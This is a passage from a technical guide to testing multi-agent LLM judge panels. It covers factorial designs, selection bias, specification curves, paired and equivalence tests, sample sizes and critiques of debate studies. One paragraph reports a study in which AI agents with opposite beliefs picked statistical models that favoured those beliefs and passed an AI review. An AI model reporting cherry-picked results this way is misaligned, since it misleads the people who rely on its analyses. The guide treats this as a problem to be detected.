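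If the settings interact, the averages can be badly wrong. Suppose every configuration scores 70%, except that complementary roles with ordinary sequential exchange score 79% regardless of the number of rounds. The fraction includes that pair only once, with one round. One round therefore averages 73%, while two and four rounds average 70%, and the tester concludes that short discussions are best. In the full grid, the pair would score 79% at all three lengths. Statisticians call this aliasing, which means the design can't distinguish the effect of one setting from the interaction of two others.

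The costs of the three designs are below. The anchor for the first row has two rounds, no roles and simultaneous exchange.

| Design | Configurations | Separate runs | Shared runs | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 7 | 39,600 | 27,000 | invisible |
| Planned third | 9 | 54,000 | 43,200 | mixed up with separate effects |
| Full crossing | 27 | 162,000 | 70,200 | measurable |

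The fraction is a poor choice here because it already runs all nine combinations of roles and exchange, though for different numbers of rounds. Extending the shorter discussions to four rounds would complete the grid with 27,000 more calls. If that is too many, a tester could drop the four-round level and run every combination of the remaining levels, which takes 37,800 calls, fewer than the fraction.

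Testing only a fraction of the combinations is more useful when there are many settings and changing each one requires new calls. Five on/off settings have 32 combinations. A well-chosen half of them is enough to estimate all five separate effects and all ten two-way interactions, as long as interactions among three or more settings are negligible.

### Fixing the levels in advance

A tester who chooses a setting's levels after seeing some results can make that setting look useful or useless. Social scientists have the same problem with choices in data analysis, and one remedy is a multiverse analysis, which runs every reasonable combination of those choices. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers list their decisions, find legitimate alternatives for each, remove combinations that make no sense, and analyse the rest, or a random sample of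 the rest if there are too many. It also recommends preregistering the options, which means recording them publicly beforehand, because deciding which options are important gives researchers another way to influence the result. Combinations that crash or never finish belong in the report too.

The levels tested for each panel setting should be ones somebody might use, including one where the setting is off, and should be far enough apart to show an effect. Since most of the change in verdicts comes in the first round, testing 1, 2 and 4 rounds is more informative than testing 3, 4 and 5. The plan should contain the exact role texts, the decision rule, the tie-break and the rule for handling unreadable replies. A small pilot on separate items can reveal a broken prompt, but its scores shouldn't decide which levels to test.

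Tuning the panel and its baselines equally, on items kept out of the final test, matters even more with a grid this large. The same 70,200 calls could run 117 single-judge prompts on all 600 items. Testing that many is unnecessary, but comparing the best of 27 panels with one untuned prompt is unfair.

### Why the best configuration looks too good

Imagine twelve configurations that all have a true accuracy of 70%. Each measured accuracy has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what 600 items give (√(0.7 × 0.3/600) is 1.9 points). The twelve scores will spread out around 70%, and the tester will pick the highest. On average, the largest of twelve draws from a normal distribution lies 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected winner scores

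70 + 1.63 × 2 = 73.3%.

The top-scoring configuration looks 3.3 points better than it is, even though all twelve are equally good. The overestimate is 1.1 points with two configurations and about 4 points with 27.

Configurations that judge the same items have correlated errors. An unusually easy set of items, for example, raises every score, which doesn't help any one configuration win. If the errors of any two configurations have correlation r, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, the expected excess for the twelve configurations would be 1.6 points instead of 3.3. Configurations read from the same discussion probably have highly correlated errors, so the excess should be smaller for the worked grid than for 27 separate experiments.

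Retesting the winner on fresh items removes the bias, however strong the correlation. The winner's score will usually drop, and the score on the fresh items is the one to report. The result is also more reassuring if neighbouring configurations in the grid do well. If a panel scores 74% with two rounds but 69% with one and with four, some of its lead is probably luck.

### Searching thousands of judge settings

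In the largest search of this kind, *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) compared 4,480 configurations of a single judge that chooses the better of two answers. The configurations were every combination of seven open models, four temperatures, 80 prompts, and judging in one order or both. The prompts differed in the format of the verdict and in whether they included an example, asked for an explanation or the judge's own answer, or used a structured data format.

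Salinas and colleagues narrowed the configurations in three steps. All 4,480 judged 400 items, the most promising 1,200 judged 1,200 items, and the best 400 judged 3,548. At each step they favoured configurations that no other beat on both accuracy and cost. This took about 4.7 million judgements instead of nearly 16 million, and cost about $2,100. They estimate that evaluating as many judges the usual way would cost over $2 million. Early elimination explains only a small part of this thousandfold saving. They also measured agreement with people item by item, whereas the usual method has each judge rank about 20 models on hundreds of questions. In addition, they ran cheap open models on rented hardware, while the $2 million estimate uses GPT-4 prices.

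On 3,000 separate test items, the best small, medium and large judges agreed with people 45%, 47% and 49% of the time. Always choosing the longer answer scored 42%. GPT-4o mini with the Arena-Hard benchmark's prompt scored 50%, but cost more than twice as much as the large judge. The search found cheaper judges, but not a more accurate one on this test. On another test set, the medium judge reached 78%, compared with 67% for GPT-4.

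The choice of model mattered most, followed closely by the format of the verdict. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each answer worked best. Judging in both orders helped, while high temperatures and requests for an explanation hurt. Some settings interacted. For instance, including an example in the prompt helped large models but hurt small ones. All seven models are now old, and Salinas and colleagues warned that results might differ for reasoning models.

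Elimination in steps suits a search for one good judge among thousands, but it is less suited to the 27 panels. If every panel first judged a ninth of the 600 items, each accuracy would have a standard error of more than 5 points, and the tester would discard panels largely by chance. The discarded panels would also have few results, which makes the method a weak basis for estimating each setting's effect.

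Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, turned the search into a tool. Its default prompt asks for two scores, s_A and s_B, and converts them into the probability that answer B is better:

P(B better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))).

If A gets 8 and B gets 5, the probability for B is 29%. Users can separately change the judge model, the prompt, the request for an explanation and the number of orders, which makes controlled comparisons easy. The program saves the full configuration and software versions with every run.

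With Gemini 3.1 Flash as the judge, the default prompt reached a kappa of 0.17 with human preferences, and the Arena-Hard prompt reached 0.16. The difference is well within the margin of error, but the default prompt cost less than half as much. Lushtaku and colleagues acknowledge that someone could tune the judge to make a favoured method look better. Their safeguards are a fixed default and shared records, so a reader should ask why a study departed from the default. Their tool runs single judges, but a panel study could keep the same kind of record.

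### Showing every defensible result

A tester can report the whole grid as a specification curve instead of reporting one winner. Simonsohn and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 for choices in data analysis. By their definition, which Linde and colleagues quote, the analyst identifies the specifications that are justified, valid and not redundant, graphs all the results, and tests them jointly. Steegen and colleagues had proposed multiverse analysis in 2016 for different ways of preparing the same data. Simonsohn and colleagues applied their method to a 2014 paper that reported that hurricanes with feminine names caused more damage. The finding did not hold up when they varied which storms to include, how to measure damage and which regression to use.

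For the worked grid, the graph would show each configuration's gain over the single judge, sorted from lowest to highest. Rows of marks below the points would show each configuration's number of rounds, roles and exchange order. If the marks for sequential exchange cluster at the high end, that setting probably matters. The same graph can include analysis choices. Ties and unreadable replies can each be counted as errors or left out, which turns 27 points into 108 without another model call.

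The points on the curve share items, first judgements and often whole discussions, so 100 positive results out of 108 amount to far fewer than 100 separate confirmations. A joint test accounts for this by tossing a coin for each item to decide whether to swap the panel's result with the single judge's in all the specifications at once. Repeating this several hundred times shows how often chance alone produces a curve as far from zero as the real one.

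Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, show why a single reported result is hard to assess. They gave AI agents the same survey data but opposite beliefs about immigration, and let each agent fit 100 statistical models and report one. The agents' conclusions differed in the direction of their beliefs, and the gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. Across this question and three others, 86% of the reports passed a methodological review by another AI model. To detect the selection, a reviewer would have needed to see all the statistical models each agent tried.

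Their remedy is the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. Among the human analyses of the immigration data, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. A panel study can report a rough equivalent, which is how many of its configurations gained at least as much as the one in its headline. If the headline configuration is the best of 27, that is one in 27, or about 4%.

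### A full crossing of models, systems and benchmarks

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) combined a factorial design with a specification curve to test whether models give equally safe answers when they work inside a larger program, called a scaffold. It crossed six models with four safety benchmarks and four ways of running the model: a direct call, a loop in which the model can use simple tools, a draft reviewed by a critic, and "map-reduce", where the model splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results. After exclusions, including all of one model's results on one benchmark, 60,112 answers remained. The models answered questions rather than judging texts, although a model graded the answers on one benchmark.

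On average, the tool loop and the critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Crossing the models with the configurations showed that these averages are a poor guide to how a particular model will behave. On questions that tempt a model to agree with the user, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Someone who changed one setting at a time, using only Claude Opus 4.6, would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion about map-reduce from someone who did the same with Llama 4.

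Gringras preregistered the main comparisons, the scoring rules and a margin of 2 points for differences too small to matter. A published log lists what changed afterwards:

| | Planned | Carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 6 |
| Main statistical model | mixed model with an effect for each item | logistic regression that allows for repeated items |
| Choices varied in the curve | a menu of 29 | 3 in the primary curve, 9 in an exploratory one |
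| Specifications | about 1,000 to 2,000 | 18 primary, 384 exploratory |

Gringras added the questions about agreeing with the user in an addendum, after realising that the original items tested factual knowledge. A further experiment compared multiple-choice with open questions. Gringras fixed its design before collecting data, but labels it exploratory because the main results prompted it.

The primary curve varied which benchmarks and models to include and how to count unreadable replies. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 specifications. The critic's effect was significant in 15 and the tool loop's in 12. In the exploratory curve, map-reduce significantly lowered safety in 233 of the 256 specifications that included it. The critic significantly improved safety in 74% of the exploratory specifications, although the planned analysis had found a slight decline, a disagreement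 that no single specification could have shown.

Even the unanimous result for map-reduce needs caution, because none of the 18 specifications varied its most likely cause. When the program split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model worked on the parts without them. Gringras restored the options on 200 items for five models. Four recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing. Much of the apparent loss of safety therefore came from this program leaving out the options.

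A specification curve can also fail to reveal plain mistakes. In a side test of commercial frameworks, the scoring program looked for a capital letter as the answer and sometimes read the word "I" as option I. This error widened the gap between two frameworks from 15 points to 48. Gringras found it by reading the raw replies, after the curve had not shown it. A tester with 27 panels should also read the raw replies to a few items from every configuration before comparing scores.

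## Deciding whether a difference, or its absence, is real

A gap between two configurations can come from their settings, from the particular items in the test, or from chance variation between runs. If there is no gap, the settings may make no difference, or the study may have been too small to detect one.

### The paired comparison

Suppose a panel and a single judge give verdicts on the same 200 items. Both are right on 120 items and both are wrong on 40, so these 160 items can't show which is better. On the remaining 40, the panel alone is right on 26 and the single judge alone on 14. The panel's accuracy is 73% and the single judge's is 67%, and the six-point gap comes entirely from the 26-to-14 split.

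McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, measures how surprising such a split would be if the two were equally accurate. Each differing item would then be like a fair coin toss. If b items favour one configuration and c favour the other, with b the larger number, the exact two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × P(at least b heads in b + c tosses).

For 26 and 14, p is 0.08. Researchers usually call a result significant if p is below 0.05, so even this six-point gap on 200 items is not significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of item-by-item analysis whenever two models answer the same questions. If the verdicts are scores, the tester can compare the two configurations' errors on each item instead.

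### ChatEval recounted

In ChatEval's first test of roles, two agents with different roles were right on 48 of the 80 questions, and two agents with the same role were right on 43. Chan and colleagues report only these totals, but the totals limit how strong the evidence can be. The evidence for different roles is strongest if exactly five questions separated the two pairs and the pair with different roles was right on all five, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. Every other split with the same totals gives a larger p-value. For example, p would be 0.30 if only the pair with different roles was right on ten questions and only the pair with the same role was right on five.

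The comparison of exchange orders is weaker still. Speaking in turn gave 48 correct verdicts and speaking simultaneously gave 44. With a difference of four, the smallest possible p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125. For GPT-4, discussion raised the count from 49 to 51, so p can't be below 0.5.

A less cautious version of the test, called mid-p, counts only half the probability of the observed split. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found in simulations that it kept false alarms close to 5% and had slightly more power than the exact test. With mid-p, a 5–0 split for roles would be significant (p = 0.031), but a 6–1 split, with one question going the other way, would not (p = 0.07). The exchange effect would not be significant under either version. A tester should choose the version before seeing the results.

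None of this shows that roles or exchange have no effect. With the split of ten to five, the 95% confidence interval for the role effect, meaning the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, would run from about −3 to +16 points. That range includes a small loss, no effect and a very large gain, so eighty questions are too few to tell which is true.

### How many items a study needs

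Power is the probability that a study will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. Testers commonly aim for 80%. For a paired comparison, the number of items needed is approximately

N = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ².

Here d is the share of items on which one configuration is right and the other wrong, and δ is the difference in accuracy to be detected. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and the 0.84 to 80% power. The formula goes back to a 1987 paper by Connor. If d is 20%, detecting a 5-point difference takes about 625 items. The table gives rounded item counts for other cases.

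| Items that differ | To detect 10 points | 5 points | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 310 | 870 |
| 20% | 155 | 625 | 1,740 |
| 40% | 310 | 1,250 | 3,490 |

If two judge setups differ on 20% of items, ChatEval's 80 questions give 80% power to detect only differences of about 14 percentage points or more. The 600 items in the worked grid give the same power to detect a difference of about 5 points in a single comparison.

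The share of items on which two configurations differ matters as much as the total number of items. *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models' fairness, calculates that the exact test needs about 30 differing pairs to detect a three-to-one split. A pilot can estimate the share. Two discussions that start from the same saved first judgements will usually differ on fewer items than panels running on different models, and so need fewer items to compare.

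Power calculators can mislead because many are designed for two configurations that judged different items. Kotawala describes the easy mistake of taking the per-group sample size from such a calculator and shrinking it by the correlation between the two sets of results. In one example, this gives 515 items when the correct number is 1,028.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. To support the claim that discussion doesn't help, a tester needs an equivalence test. The tester must set the equivalence margin, the largest difference too small to matter, before collecting the data.

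The usual test for equivalence is two one-sided tests (TOST). One tests the hypothesis that the panel is worse than the single judge by at least the margin, and the other tests the hypothesis that it is better by at least the margin. If both hypotheses are rejected at the 5% level, the two configurations count as equivalent. They also count as equivalent if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

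The next table applies a 3-point margin to four invented studies in which 20% of items differ.

| Items | Only panel right | Only single judge right | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 80 | 40 | +6.7 | +3.1 to +10.2 | +3.7 to +9.6 | a real gain, large enough to matter |
| 600 | 58 | 62 | −0.7 | −4.2 to +2.9 | −3.7 to +2.3 | undecided |
| 2,000 | 195 | 205 | −0.5 | −2.5 to +1.5 | −2.1 to +1.1 | equivalent |
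| 10,000 | 1,075 | 925 | +1.5 | +0.6 to +2.4 | +0.8 to +2.2 | a real gain, too small to matter |

The second and third studies found almost the same difference, but only the third supports a claim of equivalence. The fourth shows that a difference can be both significant and within the margin. Gringras found that the tool loop had a 0.8-point effect, which was significant after correction (p = 0.017) but equivalent to zero under the 2-point margin.

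Equivalence takes many items. If the true difference is zero, the number needed for 80% power is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²,

where m is the margin. With 20% of items differing and a margin of 3 points, this comes to about 1,900. Halving the margin quadruples the number, and if the true difference is not quite zero, the study needs more items still.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) has tables of the number of items needed for models compressed to use less memory, but the numbers are too low. Its formula uses 0.84 instead of 1.28, which gives each of the two tests 80% power. Both tests have to succeed, so the chance of showing equivalence is only about 60%. The paper's main example should require about 3,780 items instead of 2,730.

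The smaller number is enough for a one-sided question. Someone deciding whether to pay for a panel may only need to rule out a worthwhile gain, which requires just one of the two tests. With a 3-point margin and 20% of items differing, that test requires about 1,370 items.

### Choosing and justifying the margin

The best way to justify a margin is to base it on the decision that depends on the result. Suppose discussion costs 5 cents more per item than a single judge, and each wrong verdict costs $2 to correct. Discussion then pays for itself only if it raises accuracy by more than 0.05/2, or 2.5 percentage points. A smaller gain would not change the decision, so 2.5 points is a defensible margin. The margin would be far smaller in a medical or legal setting, where errors cost much more.

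Researchers have justified margins in other ways. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points because the gaps between its groups of models were 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with 3 and 7. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale because that was about a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Rater disagreement is a weak justification by itself. Raters may differ by ten points on one text while their averages over a thousand texts differ by much less, so a difference in averages can matter even if it is smaller than the disagreement on a single text.

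A wide margin makes equivalence easy to show. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean, used a 10-point margin to match the width of its difficulty bands. It found significant differences between the languages for four models, of up to 4.8 points, and still classed all four as equivalent. That margin may be reasonable for puzzle difficulty, but a panel study that used it would treat most of the reported gains from discussion as equivalent to no gain.

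Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes the test circular, because some margin will always be wide enough for the results to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the narrowest margin that its results would pass, but treats it only as a limit on how large the effect could be. When that limit is too wide to be useful, the paper calls the result inconclusive. A study that set no margin in advance can honestly report its results this way. Many studies don't set one. Singh audited 16 claims that compressed models performed as well as the originals and found that none had stated a numerical margin beforehand.

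### Repeated runs and speaking orders are not new items

A panel that judges 250 items in six speaking orders, as in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, produces 1,500 verdicts on only 250 items. An item that is hard in one order is probably hard in the other five, so treating all 1,500 verdicts as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow and the p-value too small.

If the panel's gains on the same item in different orders have a correlation of 0.7, the formula for effective votes makes an item's six verdicts equivalent to 6/(1 + 5 × 0.7), or about 1.33, independent verdicts. The 1,500 verdicts therefore carry as much information as about 333 independent ones.

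The simplest remedy is to resample whole items:

1. Draw 250 items at random from the 250, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each item drawn, keep all its verdicts from both configurations, including every run and every order.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval, and the middle 90% serves for the equivalence test.

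*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because it asks each one in several paraphrases. It also compares two sets of answers from the same model, where there is no true effect. A panel study can likewise compare two runs of the same configuration. If the analysis often reports significant differences between them, something is wrong with it.

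When items belong to larger groups, such as several questions about one passage or several essays on one topic, the tester should resample the groups. When Miller accounted for shared passages in a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Kotawala grouped the questions of a large exam benchmark by subject, and the number of questions needed to distinguish two of the models rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between them was concentrated in a few subjects.

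Resampling can't rescue a study with very few groups, such as the one that used only four detective stories.

### Verdicts that change from run to run

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee the same verdict every time. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four single judges ten times on identical comparisons, with the model version fixed and the temperature at 0. The share of verdicts that changed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. About 5% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts changed overall, but the share was about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. A likely cause, which Ayyagari did not test, is that cloud services process requests in varying groups and on different hardware, which slightly changes the calculations.

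Most of the changes cancelled out in the averages. Gemini's ranking of ten models kept the same top three and top five in every run, but the two Claude Sonnet judges reshuffled theirs in about half of the comparisons between runs. A panel may be more stable than its members if a vote cancels random changes, or less stable if a sequential discussion passes an early change on to every later speaker.

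Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. At the default temperature, an average of 13.6% of verdicts disagreed with the judge's majority verdict. At temperature 0, the figures for the two judges were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan estimates that a majority verdict needs eleven runs to match the fifty-run verdict 95% of the time. These numbers probably overstate the instability due to chance alone, because the order of the answers also varied between repeats and one judge clearly favoured the first answer.

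Repeated runs reduce this variation, but not the uncertainty that comes from the choice of items. For two configurations run K times each on N items, the variance of the average difference is

(V_items + V_runs / K) / N.

V_items is how much the true difference varies from item to item, and V_runs is how much the measured difference on one item varies from run to run. Suppose each is 0.1, which means about 20% of items differ in a single run. With 600 items, running each item five times instead of once reduces the standard error from 1.8 to 1.4 points. One run on 1,000 items is just as precise and takes 1,000 panel verdicts instead of 3,000. New items are therefore a better use of model calls, while repeats make sense when human labels are the main expense.

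*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, run-to-run variation is typically the larger part of the noise in the comparison. On a coding test with 164 questions, two models run once each had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired comparison. Pairing their results by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated runs lowered it to between 2 and 4.

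The conference version of ChatEval reports standard deviations of about one point over five runs. These show that the average scores on its 80 questions were fairly stable, but not what the scores would be on 80 other questions. If two single runs differ in their results on 20% of questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points.

Official guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *New Report* (2026), also separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Run-to-run variation is the only source of uncertainty in benchmark accuracy, while estimates of the wider accuracy also depend on which questions the benchmark includes. A claim that discussion improves essay grading is about the wider accuracy, so both sources of uncertainty apply.

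Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge. The tester should average each item's results across runs, then resample the items. A majority vote over the runs creates a new configuration, so the tester should use one only if the finished system will also vote that way. Nor should the tester lower the temperature just to reduce variation. Miller shows that this can turn questions a model gets right half the time into questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, which moves the variation from the runs to the items, where more runs can't reduce it.

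### Many comparisons

If none of 27 panels is really better or worse than the single judge, and each is tested independently with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one significant result is 75%. The chance is lower when the panels share items and first judgements, but still far above 5%.

Holm's correction, published in 1979, keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, whether or not the tests are independent. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the second with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Here are five invented results:

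| Comparison | p-value | Threshold | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.05/5 = 0.010 | yes |
| B | 0.012 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | yes |
| C | 0.020 | 0.05/3 = 0.017 | no |
| D | 0.030 | not tested | no |
| E | 0.200 | not tested | no |

Without the correction, A to D would all have counted as significant. The correction must cover every comparison the tester ran, including those left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a free program for comparing models, enforces this by testing all pairs and correcting for all of them before it shows any result.

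Correcting for multiple comparisons reduces statistical power. With 27 comparisons, detecting a 5-point difference could take about 1,250 items instead of 625. Naming one or two main comparisons in advance, such as discussion against an independent vote, reduces the number of items needed. The other comparisons can then be reported with confidence intervals but no claims of significance. *Qistas* treats its smaller categories this way, as descriptive results only.

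### Errors in the human labels

All these tests treat the human verdict as correct, but people disagree about the quality of texts. In ChatEval, each annotator matched the majority on only 69% to 76% of the questions, even though their own vote counted towards that majority.

Random labelling errors make configurations look more alike than they are. If there are two possible verdicts and a share e of the labels is wrong, regardless of what the judges said, then

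measured difference = (1 − 2e) × true difference.

With 15% of the labels wrong, a true 5-point difference appears as 3.5 points on average, so detecting it takes about 1,280 items instead of 625. Wrong labels do more harm to equivalence tests, because a true difference of 4 points shrinks to 2.8 and may pass as equivalent within a 3-point margin. A tester who knows roughly how many labels are wrong can shrink the margin in the same proportion, here to 2.1 points.

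More labels per item reduce the effect of random rater errors, but not of errors the raters share. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025) point out that human raters also err in systematic ways. If the raters favour long answers, a panel that favours long answers will look more accurate, however many of those raters vote on each item.

When there are two possible verdicts, fresh experts can check the labels by relabeling only the items on which two configurations disagree. If both configurations give the same verdict on an item, its label affects them equally and can't change the difference between them. In a study with 600 items and disagreement on 20%, the experts would need to relabel only 120, without knowing which configuration gave which verdict.

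### Averages that hide opposite effects

Singh found identical accuracy in 145 of 1,707 comparisons between a compressed model and its original. In 128 of those 145, the two models got different sets of items right.

Some of this disagreement is chance, but some can follow a pattern. Discussion might help with factual questions and hurt with matters of style, or help one model and harm another, as map-reduce did in Gringras's study. Two real effects could then cancel out and leave a non-significant average. The tester can detect them with an interaction contrast between the two groups.

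A contrast between two groups is harder to estimate than an average effect. If the groups are the same size, its standard error is twice as large, so detecting a 5-point contrast takes about 2,500 items when verdicts differ on 20% of them. But when the effects in the two groups have opposite signs, the contrast is larger than either effect. A panel that gains 5 points in one group and loses 5 in the other has an average effect of zero and a contrast of 10 points, which takes about 625 items to detect.

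When a study has several models, kinds of item, orders and runs, a mixed model can handle them together. For a comparison of a panel with a single judge on two groups of items, it could be

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁C + β₂G + β₃CG + uᵢ + vᵢC.

P is the chance of a correct verdict. C is 1 for the panel and 0 for the single judge, and G is 0 for one group of items and 1 for the other. The panel's effect is β₁ when G is 0 and β₁ + β₃ when G is 1, so β₃ is the interaction. The terms uᵢ and vᵢ are random effects, so the model treats the items as a sample from a larger population. uᵢ allows some items to be easier than others, and vᵢ allows discussion to help more on some items than on others.

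Many studies include only the first random effect. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), for example, gives each prompt its own level of difficulty to account for repeated runs. In a panel study with repeats, leaving out vᵢ would mean assuming that discussion helps equally on every item within a group, which would make the estimate of its effect look too precise. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) uses a richer structure, with separate terms for how well each model works with each surrounding program on each benchmark. It notes that these terms can change the ranking of systems even when the models' average effects stay the same.

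In NIST's tests on 22 LLMs, mixed models often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. Their results are also on the scale of odds, so a tester must convert them to percentage points before comparing them with a margin. If the full mixed model is too complex for the data, resampling by item within each group gives the same kind of answer with fewer assumptions.

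## Judging published negative results

Several papers report that multi-agent debate does not help, and readers often cite them as if they had tested the whole idea. Each paper tested particular configurations against particular baselines. Six questions help to work out how much a negative result rules out:

1. What did the researchers compare the panel with?
2. Which settings did they vary?
3. Which settings did they hold fixed?
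4. Did they tune every arm equally?
5. Could the data exclude a gain large enough to be useful?
6. Which tasks, models and configurations does the conclusion cover?

The four studies in this section are all more or less negative, but they tested different things. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with simpler ways of answering exam questions. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, did the same with more models and tasks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) studied judges who read a debate and sometimes discussed it afterwards. For *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (2026), Havranek and Irsova asked economists to rank AI reports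 on their own work.

| Study | Baselines | Varied | Held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smit and colleagues | single agent, independent vote, other prompting methods | agents, rounds, exchange, prompts | the model, in the main tests |
| Zhang and colleagues | single agent, independent vote | models; agents and rounds for some systems | each system's own prompts |
| Carro and colleagues | the judges' own earlier verdicts, a single adviser | judge models, panel size, decision rule | rounds, simultaneous exchange |
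| Havranek and Irsova | one report from a single pass | which of two debate tools | length and template of the reports |

### One number in one prompt

Smit and colleagues tested three debate systems with GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. In Multi-Persona, an "angel" answers the question, a "devil" argues against that answer, and a judge decides. In Society of Minds, the agents read one another's answers and revise their own. The third system, ChatEval, was used to answer questions instead of grading texts. The methods without debate included a single agent, self-consistency (a vote among several independent answers from one model) and Medprompt, which combines worked examples with a vote.

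On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical exam questions, the best configurations of Medprompt and Society of Minds scored 65% and 64%. ChatEval, self-consistency and the single agent each scored 60%, and Multi-Persona scored lowest, at 58%. No method scored highest on all seven datasets, and debate had no clear advantage even where the questions required reasoning.

These scores are too high because they come from the configuration that happened to do best on the test questions. Smit and colleagues therefore ran a second comparison, with settings chosen on other datasets. For MedQA, for example, they used each system's configuration with the highest average accuracy on the two other medical datasets. They did this for systems with and without debate, so none could benefit from a configuration that got lucky on the test questions. On medical questions, every system except Multi-Persona beat the single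 agent, and self-consistency and Medprompt did best. On the non-medical datasets, the single agent beat every system except Multi-Persona and self-consistency.

This tuning is fair, but it makes the test hard because a configuration that suits two datasets may not suit a third. Someone building a real system would tune the configuration on labelled items from their own task.

The researchers then added one instruction to the devil's prompt, telling the devil to agree with the other agent a given percentage of the time. On 376 questions from MedQA, raising that percentage improved Multi-Persona by about 15%. A similar instruction improved Society of Minds by about 5% and hardly affected ChatEval. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains. On all of MedQA, with the percentage set to 90, Multi-Persona overtook every other method, including Medprompt at 65%. It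 had started at 58%, so it gained at least 7 points.

No other setting had come close to this. With a maximum of two, three or four rounds, Multi-Persona scored 57%, 56% and 58%. Six ChatEval configurations, with two or three rounds and all three of its communication strategies, scored between 58% and 60%. A researcher who varied only the rounds would have concluded that Multi-Persona was a poor system however many rounds it ran. The data would have supported that conclusion for the default devil, but the conclusion would have been wrong for a devil that usually agrees.

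Part of the gain probably came from the debate spoiling fewer correct answers. The default devil contradicted correct answers too, and the system's final answers were less accurate, on average, than the first agent's opening ones. A more agreeable devil contradicts fewer correct answers. But no single-agent configuration scored above 60% on MedQA, so this effect is unlikely to explain a score above 65% by itself.

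The positive result needs the same scrutiny as the negative one. The 376 questions used to find a good percentage are among the 1,273 used to report the record, so about 30% of the test questions were not new. The competing methods also had no comparable search for a better instruction. The best percentage depends on the task: high agreement helped on MedQA and another medical dataset but hurt on CIAR, a set of 50 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions. The setting carried over to GPT-4, but poorly to Mixtral 8x7B.

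Smit and colleagues conclude that debate is more sensitive to its settings than other methods are. The agreement result supports this for Multi-Persona, but the general claim is doubtful because they also report that scores varied most for self-consistency, the single agent and a third method without debate.

Dataset size also limits what a null result can show. If two systems differ on 20% of questions, MedQA has 80% power to detect a gap of about 3.5 points, while CIAR, with only 50 questions, has the same power only for a gap of about 17 points. A finding of no gain on CIAR therefore rules out only large gains.

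### More agents and rounds, with the same prompts

Zhang and colleagues ran five debate systems, including the three above, on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming, none of which involved grading texts. They used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1, allowed about six model calls per question, and repeated each experiment three times.

The main baseline was a single agent told to think step by step. No debate system significantly beat it in more than a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Four systems won in about 15% of combinations, and Multi-Persona never won. Self-consistency did better still in most cases, including when it used a similar number of tokens.

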